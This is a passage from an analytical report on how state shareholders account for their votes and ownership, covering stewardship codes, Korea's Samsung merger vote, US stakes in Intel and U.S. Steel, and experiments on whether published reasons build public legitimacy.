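The 2025 revision of Japan's code was mostly about relations between investors and companies. Shares are often registered in the name of a bank or other nominee, so a company may not know who decides how to vote them. Investors should now tell a company how many of its shares they hold if it asks, and publish a policy on how they will respond to such requests. The FSA also encouraged investors to approach companies together, and cut passages it thought investors had already absorbed. It warned in *Revision of the Stewardship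 Code* (2025) that adding detailed requirements could leave the reform without substance. Britain shortened its own code in the same month, for much the same reason.

The European Union put vote disclosure into law. Article 3g of its revised Shareholder Rights Directive, adopted in 2017, applies to asset managers, life insurers and occupational pension funds. They have to publish an engagement policy and report every year on how they carried it out, with a general description of their voting and an explanation of the most significant votes. They also have to disclose how they voted, but they may leave out votes that are insignificant because of the subject or the size of the holding. An investor may decline to do any of this if it publishes a clear and reasoned explanation, so "comply or explain" is a legal requirement.

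The exception for small holdings could exclude many votes from the rule, because an investor with tiny stakes in thousands of companies might decide that most of its votes are insignificant. Japan's code has no such threshold. Britain adopted the directive's requirements before it left the EU and kept them alongside its voluntary code.

### Whether codes change how investors vote

Stewardship codes are hard to evaluate because investors choose whether to sign them. If signatories vote against management more often than other investors, the code may have made them tougher, or they may have signed because they were already active and had plenty to report. Comparing an investor before and after it signs doesn't solve the problem, because it may have decided to take stewardship more seriously, hired staff and signed the code all in the same year.

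Daisuke Uchida and Toru Yoshikawa avoided part of this problem by studying companies instead of signatories. They examined 7,887 proposals to elect directors at 495 of Japan's largest listed companies, before and after the 2017 revision. According to Waseda University's summary of the results, *Enhancing Shareholder Accountability* (2025), votes against the board's candidates rose significantly after the revision. The increase was concentrated at companies with many domestic institutional shareholders, while those with more foreign institutions saw little or no change. Opposition was strongest against directors who seemed to be underperforming or unqualified, so investors were apparently not just voting "against" to look independent.

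The foreign-owned companies serve as a rough comparison group. If Japanese boards had become worse, or shareholders everywhere more demanding, opposition should have risen at those companies too. But the comparison can't rule out the effect of other reforms that affected domestic investors in particular, and Japan was changing its corporate governance in several ways at the time. The study also measured only opposition to directors, not whether companies became better run.

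The Japanese result differs from the American one, where Cremers and Romano found no sign that compulsory disclosure made mutual funds tougher on boards. One possible reason is that Japanese institutions had been more deferential to begin with. They had often supported a company's candidates to stay on good terms with it, and a published record made that habit visible. Uchida and Yoshikawa offer another explanation, that domestic institutions depend on the local regulator's approval and foreign ones don't.

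If they are right, Cheffins's 2010 objection looks stronger: a national code has most influence over domestic institutions, and these no longer dominated British share registers. Cheffins and Reddy report a consensus that the 2010 and 2012 codes failed to increase engagement. They describe the evidence on the 2020 code as fragmentary but see no meaningful improvement, and they expect none from the 2026 version. Both had argued earlier that the code was unlikely to work, so they are not neutral, but a regulator with strong evidence of success would probably not have cut the engagement principles so sharply.

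They blame the incentives of ordinary institutional investors. Suppose a fund manager spends £100,000 on persuading a company to change, and this raises the company's value by £5 million. If the manager's clients own 1 percent of the shares, they gain £50,000, half of what the work cost. Whatever the reporting standard, the rest of the gain goes to shareholders who did nothing, including the clients of rival managers.

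Japanese investors described a similar problem in a 2023 survey of 136 institutions for the FSA. They complained of too few staff, too little time and weak incentives to spend money on stewardship. Companies that the FSA interviewed said most meetings with investors were useful, but some recalled investors who asked questions from a template and never followed up on the answers.

### How far codes fit a state investor

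The British and Japanese codes both define stewardship as a responsibility towards clients and beneficiaries. Savva, in *Plus Ça Change, Plus c'est la Même Chose*, objects that even these people don't all want the same thing. A pension fund member about to retire may prefer income now, while a younger one would rather wait for growth. A state investor has a wider version of this problem because it also answers to citizens who will never draw a pension from the fund but may object to what it owns or what it makes companies do.

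These citizens have less power than a client. Savva says the British framework relies on a "market for stewardship", in which clients read the reports and put pressure on managers who disappoint them. A client can ultimately take its money elsewhere, but a Norwegian who dislikes how NBIM votes can't move a share of the oil fund to another manager. A report that only informs clients therefore leaves out parliament, the most important forum for a state investor.

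The codes also have a narrower purpose than many state owners do. British signatories engage "to maintain or enhance the value of assets". The US government may have had good reasons for keeping Granite City Works open, but preserving jobs there could well have lowered the value of U.S. Steel. A government that had signed the British code could at best have reported the episode under Principle 2, which covers market-wide and systemic risks. It would have had to present a public policy as a way to protect returns, by arguing that closing the plant threatened its other investments.

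The form of the shareholding is less of an obstacle. The British code extends beyond listed shares, and for other assets signatories explain how they have used their rights and give examples. A golden share could count as one of these assets. But the signatory chooses the examples and can leave out confidential details. A government that wants to keep its threats private can also decline to sign.

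GPIF, Japan's public pension fund, signed the country's stewardship code in May 2014, three months after it appeared. According to its *Endorsement to the Third Revision of Japan's Stewardship Code* (2025), it accepted the latest version and updated its stewardship policy that December. Korea's public pension fund has also adopted its country's code. GPIF invests in shares through outside managers and gives them principles for stewardship and voting. This keeps a very large state body at some distance from Japanese companies, but it makes the votes harder to follow. Under the 2017 guidance, an asset owner can meet the expectation on voting records by requiring its managers to publish theirs and saying where to find them. A Japanese citizen who wants to know how the fund's shares were voted at one company may therefore have to look through several managers' websites.

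Norway's fund would be in a weaker position than GPIF because it invests only abroad. That makes it a foreign investor in every market, and foreign investors hardly reacted in the Japanese study. The EU's directive doesn't cover sovereign wealth funds or ministries. NBIM therefore publishes detailed voting pages more because of Norwegian politics and its own choices than because of any code.

When a state investor does sign its own country's code, a public authority is checking another part of the state. The FRC calls itself independent and impartial, but the government sets its remit and changed it in 2023. The FSA is a government agency.

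Japan has since added a second set of standards, the Asset Owner Principles of August 2024, which deals more directly with public funds. The principles also apply on a "comply or explain" basis, and cover how an owner sets its investment policy, chooses its managers and accounts to the people with a stake in the fund. Seventeen institutions, nine of them public, had accepted them by that October. Each is expected to report to the ministry responsible for it. Unlike the readers of a stewardship report, a ministry can question a fund and demand changes, but it doesn't have to do so in public.

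## How do other state owners account for their shareholdings?

Stewardship codes treat a state fund like any other investor. Two international standards specifically address states: the Santiago Principles for sovereign wealth funds, and the OECD's guidelines for companies that a state owns or controls. Both are voluntary, and neither seems to cover some of the newest state shareholdings, including the US government's stake in Intel.

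### What the international standards ask for

In 2008, several Western governments suspected that foreign sovereign wealth funds might buy companies for political ends. That year, the 26 founding members of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF) wrote the Santiago Principles, a set of 24 principles on governance, investment and risk. IFSWF's *The Santiago Principles* describes them as subordinate to local law.

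Under Principle 21, as set out in IFSWF's *Implementing the Santiago Principles* (2016), a fund that uses its ownership rights should protect the financial value of its investments and disclose its "general approach to voting", including the main factors behind it. A fund could disclose this in a paragraph without publishing any votes. Under Principle 17, funds should disclose financial information that will "enhance trust in recipient countries", so this information is meant more for the governments that receive the money than for the citizens who own it.

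Members assess themselves against the principles. According to IFSWF, the forum has also had a formal review of these self-assessments every three years since 2016. Other scrutiny varies by country. Australia's Future Fund includes its self-assessment in an annual report that goes before parliament. At Azerbaijan's oil fund, an internal team prepares the assessment and senior managers approve it before publication.

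The OECD's *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) recommend that a government publish an ownership policy that sets out which office is responsible for what. The government should also give its reasons for owning each company, answer to representative bodies such as parliament for the policy, and publish a yearly report on all its companies. A single body should exercise the state's ownership rights, or at least coordinate them. The state should keep ownership separate from regulation and stay out of day-to-day management. The guideline on voting is much less detailed and only recommends that the state attend shareholder meetings and use its votes effectively.

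These guidelines apply only where the state owns or controls a company. A golden share can amount to control, depending on the power it gives the state, and so can a minority stake if an agreement gives the state a controlling influence. Holdings through pension funds and asset managers normally aren't covered. U.S. Steel might therefore be covered, but Intel probably isn't, because the government has agreed to vote with Intel's board. The Santiago Principles don't apply to Intel either, since the Commerce Department is not a sovereign wealth fund.

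### Ownership policies in Norway and Sweden

Norway's ministries own shares in about 70 companies directly, separately from the oil fund. The largest is the energy company Equinor, in which the state holds 67 percent. The government explains its ownership to parliament in a white paper every few years. The 2022 edition, *Greener and More Active State Ownership*, gives the state's reason for owning each company and states whether it mainly wants a financial return or is pursuing a public policy goal that the market would not meet. Parliament must authorize the purchase or sale of shares, and the Auditor General reviews how ministers manage them.

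A voting record would add less for Equinor than it does for Norway's fund. The state owns two thirds of Equinor's shares and decides practically every vote, so anyone can tell from the result how the ministry voted. The conversations before the meeting are harder for outsiders to follow.

In 2015 Norway's industry minister, Monica Mæland, lost confidence in the chair of Telenor, a telecommunications company 54 percent owned by the state. She said he had not told her everything he knew about a corruption case at VimpelCom, in which Telenor held a large stake. He resigned without a shareholder vote, so a voting record would not have shown the state's most important act as Telenor's owner that year. But it was publicly known which minister was responsible, and parliament's scrutiny committee held hearings on the affair.

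The Swedish government similarly publishes one ownership policy for its companies and reports to parliament on them every year. Members of parliament can attend many of the companies' general meetings. When the government wants a wholly owned company to perform a public task, it can have the general meeting adopt a written instruction. A Swedish minister who wanted to keep a steelworks open would therefore have an established way to make the request in writing, unlike the officials who intervened at Granite City.

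The Norwegian and Swedish policies work best for companies the state controls. Readers can learn from them what the state wants in general and whom to blame, but seldom why it made a particular decision.

### Temasek and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority

Temasek, an investment company wholly owned by Singapore's finance minister in his official capacity, doesn't have to publish its accounts, but since 2004 it has issued an annual review with the value of its portfolio, long-term returns and major holdings. The government says it doesn't direct Temasek's investments. The president must approve appointments to the board. Temasek describes how it engages with companies but, unlike NBIM, doesn't publish a list of its votes.

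Temasek sometimes explains its failures. It wrote off $275 million after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and the finance minister answered questions about the loss in parliament. In May 2023, Temasek said it had cut the pay of the investment team and senior managers. This is a consequence in Bovens's sense, but the public can't judge its size because Temasek didn't say how much it cut.

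The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) publishes its 20-year and 30-year returns and its allocation range for each type of asset, but not the total value of its investments. It says it generally doesn't use its voting rights, except to protect its financial interests or to oppose proposals that would harm shareholders as a group. This short statement appears to satisfy Principle 21 of the Santiago Principles. Outsiders have no practical way to check whether ADIA follows it, and Abu Dhabi has no elected parliament that could question the fund about its voting.

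### Korea's vote for the Samsung merger

The National Pension Service (NPS), Korea's public pension fund, was already publishing its votes in 2015. That July it voted for a merger between two Samsung group companies, and a former minister later went to prison over the decision.

The merger was between Cheil Industries and Samsung C&T. Lee Jae-yong, the heir to the Samsung group, owned 23 percent of Cheil but no shares in Samsung C&T, which held a valuable stake in Samsung Electronics. Samsung C&T's shareholders would receive about 0.35 Cheil shares for each share they owned. The lower the value put on Samsung C&T, the more of the merged company Lee would own. Elliott, an American hedge fund with 7 percent of Samsung C&T, said the price was far too low. ISS, Glass Lewis and the pension fund's Korean adviser all recommended voting against the merger.

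NPS owned 11.2 percent of Samsung C&T and also held shares in Cheil. Its rules allowed its internal investment committee to refer difficult cases to a panel of outside experts, which had opposed a merger in another business group, SK, only weeks before. The committee did not refer the merger of Samsung C&T and Cheil to the panel and decided to support it. Shareholders approved the merger on July 17 with 69.5 percent of the votes cast. It needed two thirds, so it would have failed if NPS had voted against it.

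The full story came out through a criminal investigation into President Park Geun-hye. Courts found that Moon Hyung-pyo, then the minister of health and welfare, whose ministry supervised NPS, had abused his authority to secure the fund's support. Officials had worked to keep the case away from the outside panel. The fund's chief investment officer, Hong Wan-sun, had used an inflated estimate of the merger's benefits to steer the committee towards approval. In 2017 a court sentenced both men to two and a half years in prison, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2022. Courts also convicted Lee of bribing Park but acquitted him in a separate case about the merger and related accounting. The Supreme Court confirmed the acquittal in July 2025.

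The published vote accurately showed that NPS had supported a deal its advisers opposed. That was a good reason to ask questions, but the vote couldn't show that a minister had interfered. To establish that, investigators needed the power to seize documents and question officials. Publishing a reason might even have made things worse, because NPS could have cited the inflated estimate and sounded convincing.

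Elliott and another American fund, Mason, also brought arbitration claims against Korea under its trade agreement with the United States. Elliott claimed $770 million, and in June 2023 a tribunal awarded it about $53.6 million plus interest and costs. Another tribunal awarded Mason about $32 million plus interest in April 2024. Korea argued that NPS had acted as an ordinary shareholder and that its vote was not a government measure. The Elliott tribunal rejected this and attributed the vote to the state. Korea challenged the Elliott award in London, where the Court of Appeal revived its case in July 2025. Earlier that year, a Singapore court rejected Korea's challenge to the Mason award.

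In 2018 NPS changed its procedures so that the investment committee must hand over a case if three members of the outside panel ask for it. A minister who wanted a particular result would find it harder to keep the panel out. In 2019 the fund also began publishing its votes before meetings if it owned at least 10 percent of a company or if the company made up at least 1 percent of its Korean share portfolio, a test the Samsung C&T vote would have met.

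That March, NPS announced that it would oppose another term on Korean Air's board for the airline's chairman, Cho Yang-ho. He lost his seat the next day. The new rules gave other shareholders and the press a chance to react, but only about a day to do so.

### Intel and a vote fixed by contract

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. Intel's press release described this as "passive ownership", with no board seat and no rights to information. Its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, describes the terms in more detail.

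The Commerce Department must vote for the board's candidates and proposals, and against anything the board doesn't recommend. It need not break the law to do so, and it may vote as it likes on three subjects:

- actions that would violate the agreement or the warrants that came with it;
- attempts to end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government;
- proposals that would seriously hinder Intel in meeting its obligations under the agreement or the warrants.

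The second exception could be broad, because almost any dispute with Washington might damage the relationship. The filing doesn't specify who decides whether a proposal falls under the exception.

For routine business, though, the contract is a better guide to the government's votes than many published voting policies would be. Intel (2026) reported only vote totals from its May 13 annual meeting, not how each shareholder voted. Craig Barratt, one of the 11 directors elected, received about 3.17 billion votes in favour and 48 million against. If Commerce kept to the agreement, its shares were among those in favour. A voting record would confirm this but add little, because the government gave up most of its freedom to vote in the agreement.

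When Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was preparing a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, he called Lutnick first. Lutnick approved of the idea, according to unnamed sources in Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). Tan may simply have been keeping a large shareholder informed. But the US government also buys chips, awards grants and sets export rules, so it has more power than its formal rights as a "passive" shareholder suggest. Intel's own filing warned investors about the government's "substantial additional powers" over the laws that affect the company.

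A lawsuit has made public how the government got its shares in Intel. Court documents reported by WIRED include Intel's notes of a call with David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, writes that Shapiro told the company's finance chief not to mistake the talks for a negotiation. He accepted that the board could refuse, but said this would have consequences he couldn't predict. The board recorded in its minutes that the economic terms were unattractive in their current form. Two days later the directors approved a deal in which the government released $8.9 billion in grants Intel had already won and took the shares in return.

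Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including faster payment. A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026. Paisner's lawsuit has already revealed more about the government's conduct than the filing did.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The public knows a good deal about who holds power over U.S. Steel. Fortune reported that, besides the plant closures described earlier, the golden share lets the president block the company from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, changing its name, transferring jobs or production abroad, or reincorporating overseas.

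Spotlight PA (2025) found that the company's charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump" or his designee while he is president. Under any other president, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce Departments. The White House said the share belonged to whoever was president, which is hard to reconcile with the charter's wording.

Trump (2025) named the people who would act for him in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He chose William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the vetoes, and appointed David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, to the company's board. This appears to be the same Shapiro who had spoken to Intel.

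When the companies announced the deal, they said the government would appoint an "independent" director, according to S&P Global. The OECD doesn't count civil servants as independent, though it allows them to serve on boards if the state chooses them on merit and applies conflict-of-interest rules. Shapiro's position is also awkward because as a director he should act for U.S. Steel, but he works for the department that can veto its decisions.

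The letter came two months after the Granite City intervention. Neither the letter nor the charter requires the government to announce when it uses or threatens to use a veto. Researchers can read the veto powers in the charter but have to rely on journalists to learn how officials use them.

### The wider American portfolio

The US government announced 39 deals involving direct ownership, worth $27.7 billion, between January 2025 and July 30, 2026, according to *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026), a tracker by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The Commerce Department accounted for 24 of the deals. The companies include rare earth miners, chipmakers and quantum computer builders.

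A think tank keeps the most complete list, which is itself a problem. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, found no consolidated public list from the government. At least four agencies hold the stakes, and a Treasury spokesperson said they report them "in different ways", depending on the legal authority. There are no securities filings to consult for privately held companies, and some announced deals were closer to outline terms than signed contracts. The federal budget records the purchase of shares as spending, so no budget document showed the rise in the Intel stake's value from $8.9 billion to $42 billion.

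Outside trackers supply some of the missing information, but their totals aren't interchangeable. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts companies instead of deals. It includes golden shares and unused warrants, which give the government a right to buy shares later. It leaves out investments by the Development Finance Corporation, a development bank that Congress explicitly authorized in 2018 to buy shares. One reason to want an official list is that the government would have to decide what to count.

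The United States has accounted for its shareholdings better in the past. When it took about 60 percent of General Motors in 2009, the Obama administration published a short set of principles saying it would stay out of daily management, put no government employees on boards, vote only on major matters such as electing directors, and sell as soon as practicable. The government sold its last GM shares in 2013. The bank rescue fund that paid for the stake, the Troubled Asset Relief Program, had its own inspector general, a congressional oversight panel and regular audits. Even so, Roytburg notes, the inspector general told Congress in 2009 that taxpayers weren't learning what the recipients did with the money.

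The table compares these owners with Norway's fund.

| Owner | Legal mandate | Ownership policy | Votes | Published reasons | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | Law and finance ministry mandate | Public voting guidelines | Published, usually five days ahead | For votes against the board | Parliament and ministry |
| Norwegian ministries | Constitution; parliament authorizes purchases and sales | White paper to parliament | Often clear from the result | For owning each company | Parliament and Auditor General |
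| Swedish government | Company law and decisions of parliament | Public policy and yearly report | Often clear from the result | For the state's ownership | Parliament and National Audit Office |
| Temasek | Company law; constitution protects its past reserves | Charter and annual review | No full list | General approach | President and questions in parliament |
| ADIA | Emirate law | General statement | No full list | General approach | The emirate's own authorities |
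| Korea's NPS | Pension law | Public voting guidelines | Published, some before meetings | For votes against | National Assembly and state auditors |
| US stake in Intel | CHIPS Act, disputed in court | Contract terms only | Mostly fixed by contract | None required by the contract | Congress and courts |
| US golden share in U.S. Steel | National security agreement | Charter lists the vetoes | No routine notice of vetoes | None required by the charter | Congress and courts |

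### Critics and defenders of the American stakes

Critics object first to the legal basis for the government's Intel stake. The plaintiffs in the Intel lawsuit argue that the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chipmaking, doesn't let the government demand shares in return for a grant. Lutnick has asked the court to dismiss the case, saying that federal law authorized the deal and that the deal matters for the defence industry. Rami and Griffin (2026) write in *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* that a ruling against Lutnick would cast doubt on other stakes bought under the same law.

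The Cato Institute complains that the administration made its deals unilaterally while Republicans in Congress did nothing. The deals also raise concerns about conflicts of interest. Roytburg reports that, according to ethics filings, accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. Still, Reason's *Trump has used taxpayer money to purchase stakes in dozens of companies* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected a ban on government stakes in businesses tied to the president, his family or members of his cabinet. Without such a ban, there should at least be a public record of who approved each deal and why.

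Defenders point out that the Intel stake has made taxpayers a large paper profit. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, called it "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". Share deals also have support on the left. The Nation (2026) contrasts their speed with a Biden-era clean energy fund that took two years to commit its grants, after which Trump cancelled the programme. It cites Granite City as a success and sees public stakes as a way to make the economy more democratic.

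The argument about speed is fair when a government is buying shares or acting on them, but it doesn't explain why officials can't publish their reasons a month later. If democratic control is the aim, voters also need to know what the government has asked companies to do. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are already considering how they might use the stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election. People in both parties therefore have a reason to want rules before their opponents take control of the shares.

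Most of the proposals in Congress limit the size or duration of the stakes. A House bill described in Reason's *Trump keeps taking equity shares of private companies* (2026) would cap government ownership of a company at 15 percent and require an eventual sale. The Senate committee's defence bill would allow the Pentagon to own up to half of a company, within a total of $500 million. A third bill, listed in Quiver Quantitative's *S. 4798* (2026), would sell federal stakes to pay down the national debt.

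A cap on ownership would not limit the government's power over U.S. Steel, which comes from a single share with no ordinary economic value. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, has already written to Lutnick with questions about Intel. Congressional committees, which can compel witnesses to testify, could ask for a list of every time an official used, or threatened to use, the government's shareholder rights. The Korean case suggests that they should also ask for the internal papers.

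## Does publishing reasons make the public accept a decision?

In its 2025 white paper on the fund, the Norwegian government linked openness to legitimacy. This could mean that publishing reasons gives an institution a stronger right to decide, which is a matter for argument, or that doing so makes the public more willing to accept its decisions, which researchers can test.

### From publicity to legitimacy

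The argument that publishing reasons makes power more rightful has four premises:

1. A body that holds power over people owes them reasons for how it uses that power.
2. If the body publishes its reasons, people can test them.
3. Reasons that people can test limit what the body can do.
4. Power with such limits is more rightful than power without them.

A state fund would have a weak case for rejecting the first premise on the grounds that, like a private investor, it is only managing its property, because the property belongs to the public. The tribunal in the Elliott case also attributed the Korean pension fund's vote to the state. It is less clear who is entitled to the reasons. Norwegians own the oil fund, but the people with the most at stake in its decisions on Walmart and Rio Tinto worked in shops and factories abroad or lived near an Indonesian mine.

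Published reasons may be too vague to test. NBIM's standard paragraph on ACCR's resolution at BP, for example, contained nothing specific that critics could dispute. A specific reason may still be false, like the Korean pension fund's inflated estimate of the Samsung merger's benefits.

The third premise fails if a body decides first and looks for respectable reasons afterwards, or if it holds the real discussion elsewhere. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) notes that politicians often settle recorded votes in private. Openness can even make a decision worse by stopping committee members from sharing what they know before they vote, as *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* reports. *Show me what you've got*, a 2025 experiment with 932 Finnish officials, found that a duty to disclose had minimal overall effect on their decisions about foreign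 aid, though it changed how they judged projects.

Norway offers better evidence that published reasons can constrain later decisions. Stoltenberg would have had little reason to worry about the Caterpillar decision if the Bank could ignore its earlier reasoning in later cases. But the government then avoided this constraint by changing the procedure.

Publishing reasons may not make a fund's power legitimate, even if it does constrain the fund. Suppose a fund sold its shares in every company that criticized the government and gave that as its reason each time. Anyone could check the reason against the fund's sales and predict the next one, but it would still be a bad reason. The argument therefore needs a standard for which reasons are acceptable.

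### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, proposed such a standard for health insurers in 1997, according to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*. No insurer or health service can pay for every treatment, and people disagree about who should come first. Many would give the sickest some priority, for example, but disagree about how much when the same money would do more good for others. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains that Daniels and Sabin thought people could agree more easily on a fair process than on the right principles.

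*From General Principles to Procedural Values* distinguishes a right decision from a legitimate one. Its example is a "not guilty" verdict, which someone can accept as the result of a fair trial while believing that the defendant did it.

The framework has four conditions, which *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* sets out in applying them to a Ugandan hospital:

- **Publicity:** the public has access to decisions and the reasons for them.
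- **Relevance:** the reasons rest on evidence and principles that "fair-minded" people can agree are relevant. Fair-minded people are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to one another.
- **Appeal and revision:** people can challenge a decision, and the decision maker can change it in light of what they say.
- **Enforcement:** voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the body meets the other three conditions.

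These conditions are hard to meet, even for well-meaning experts. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* used them to evaluate a Canadian programme for managing waiting times. Most of the programme's expert panels relied on similar, defensible reasons, but the programme had not tried to spell these out or apply them consistently. Members of the public took no part, so nobody knew whether they would have found the same reasons relevant. In the evaluation, the relevance condition was only partly met.

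Other writers have applied the framework outside rationing. *Fair priority setting in gene-editing research*, for example, extends it to research funding and adds that decision makers should also publish their uncertainties. The table applies the four conditions to Norway's fund.

| Condition | NBIM's votes at BP, 2026 | Exclusion of Cognyte, 2022 | A company the Council has assessed under the interim rules |
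|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Votes public before the meeting, with a reason for only one | Recommendation and decision public after the sale | No publication of the assessment |
| Relevance | Public guidelines, but a standard text that doesn't discuss the proposal | Public criteria, applied to stated evidence | Same criteria, applied out of public view |
| Appeal and revision | Five days to object, with no right to an answer | Company could comment on a draft; yearly review; no outside appeals body | No rights specified for the company |
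| Enforcement | Supervision by the central bank, ministry and parliament | Guidelines required publication, and an explanation if the Bank chose a milder measure | Parliament can ask questions but may not know the company's name |

The voting pages do worst on opportunities to appeal. A hospital can reconsider a refusal of treatment, but NBIM can't change its vote once the shareholder meeting is over. After that, an objector can only try to change the guidelines for future votes.

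The old exclusion procedure came closer to meeting the conditions, but it gave rights mainly to companies. A person whom a government had spied on using Cognyte's software could send the Council a tip but could not appeal if the Council did nothing.

The other weakness was enforcement, since parliament approved the suspension on the day Labour proposed it. A requirement to hold a hearing first would have given the Council, companies and campaigners a chance to object before the assessments became secret, while still leaving parliament able to change its own rules, as a democratic parliament must be.

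### What experiments have found

Daniels and Sabin made a normative claim, so a fund could meet all four conditions and the public could still resent its decisions. Most tests of public acceptance use vignettes, which are short stories about a decision. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions, then ask them how fair the decision was or whether they would accept it. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers larger than chance would produce must come from the text.

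Much of this work comes from Jenny de Fine Licht of the University of Gothenburg. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2011), she, Naurin and colleagues studied decisions at a school. People accepted the procedure significantly more readily when a closed meeting was followed by a careful justification of the decision. Opening the whole process raised acceptance more than this only if it showed people arguing respectfully and rationally. This is encouraging for the old Norwegian model, in which the Council worked in private and published its reasoning later.

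Explanations can also help after an unpopular decision. In *Det är inte över förrän det är över* (de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson 2023), 2,911 people read about the closure of a fictional school in their municipality, and another 3,704 imagined that their own child went there. In the second group, acceptance and trust rose if officials told parents directly, explained what the closure would achieve or let them help decide how to carry it out. This held whether or not the officials had consulted parents beforehand. The Swedish summary gives no effect sizes and includes an explicit caution that real politics differs from written stories.

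A Dutch experiment with 1,546 people gives a better idea of the size of such effects. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues gave a control group only a general description of a regulator. The other participants also read that the regulator had given an offender a second chance and later punished it. Some learned why, some learned how the regulator had reached the decision, and some learned both.

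The information accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in trust. It raised trust in the education and health inspectorates but had no statistically significant effect on trust in the financial regulator, the most similar of the three to an investment fund. Only 28 percent of participants said they had a reasonable idea of what the financial regulator does, compared with more than half for each of the others. The researchers suggest that finance may be too abstract and technical for a few paragraphs to make the regulator feel less distant.

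Overall, participants who learned the reasons trusted the regulators no more than those who learned only what had happened. Learning the reasons made an additional difference only for the education inspectorate, whose decision participants considered the hardest. The control group didn't read about any decision, and participants generally approved of the punishment. Some of the apparent effect of openness may therefore have come from hearing that a regulator had done something popular.

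These modest results are typical. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022), an analysis of 49 studies, found that transparency had an average effect on trust of 0.13, positive but small by the usual conventions. The effect was weaker for openness about decision-making than for other kinds. A broader review, *25 Years of Transparency Research*, concluded that transparency was better at increasing participation and reducing corruption than at creating trust or legitimacy.

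### When openness doesn't help

People may respond more to a reputation for openness than to openness itself. *Transparency actually* (de Fine Licht) reports an experiment with 1,099 participants. Those who thought a decision was transparent judged the procedure fairer and were more willing to accept the result, but their impression came largely from cues, such as an outsider's statement about how open the process was. The actual degree of openness had no direct effect on acceptance. Norway's fund scores well in international transparency rankings, so a headline about its ranking might improve its public standing more than publishing 108,000 votes.

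Knowing that they could look something up probably isn't enough to reassure people. *Latent transparency and trust in government* reports two American experiments that reminded people of their rights under the Freedom of Information Act. Their trust in government agencies stayed about the same or fell slightly. A voting archive that hardly anyone opens may also fail to reassure the public.

Openness can backfire when a decision involves weighing lives against money. de Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, argued that transparency works less well for such decisions. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) describes two of her scenarios. When the decision was to close a library, people who saw an open process accepted the result even if they disagreed with it. When the decision was to refuse funding for traffic dividers, an open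 process made people more willing to protest, while a justification given afterwards made them less willing. Her doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, draws on five experiments and also reports negative effects for questions of life and death.

The Norwegian committee raised the idea that financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones. Under such a rule, an honest explanation might be that a company was contributing to killings but was too valuable to sell. If de Fine Licht's results carry over, the public would like this decision less the more it saw of how the two considerations were weighed. That is hardly an argument for secrecy, since citizens may be right to object.

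Kalaycı, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Trust Gap through Proactive Transparency*, compared reactions at a Turkish university during the pandemic to favourable and unfavourable information released by public authorities. Favourable information raised trust directly, but it also looked more biased, which lowered trust. Unfavourable information had the opposite effects. An investor that fills its stewardship report with successful engagements can expect some of the same suspicion.

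A secretive process also reduced support for the resulting policy in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, a German survey experiment on trade negotiations. *Transparency and trust*, a book of three experiments, calls openness a "hygiene factor", meaning that people resent its absence but give little credit for its presence. Norway may therefore lose more trust by withdrawing the Council's assessments than it gained by publishing them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

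### What kind of reason works

The wording of a reason seems to matter. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany about three decisions: an asylum seeker's request to move, a daycare place and admission to a master's degree. Some participants learned only the outcome. Others also learned that the decision followed "applicable regulations", what the general criteria were, how the criteria applied to the person, or what would have had to be different for another result.

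Reasons about the individual case made the decision seem fairer than more abstract reasons or no reasons did. By this measure, the paragraph NBIM usually gives from its guidelines is the less effective kind of explanation. Its comments on Musk's pay award are closer to the case-specific kind.

But a poor explanation may also lead people to accept a decision. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found that explanations of any form increased trust in the recommendations of a digital police service. They suggest that people may reward a government for making the effort to explain. If so, a fund could gain trust with text that contains nothing a critic could test, and public acceptance would be weak evidence that the publicity argument had worked.

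Expertise has its own effect on legitimacy. Rimkutė and Mazepus (2025), in *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies*, asked 1,476 Dutch people about the EU's food safety agency and its assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate. Stressing the scientific basis of the agency's work increased its legitimacy, while a bad reputation lowered it more than a good one raised it. The professional standing of the Council's members may similarly have reassured people who never read a recommendation.

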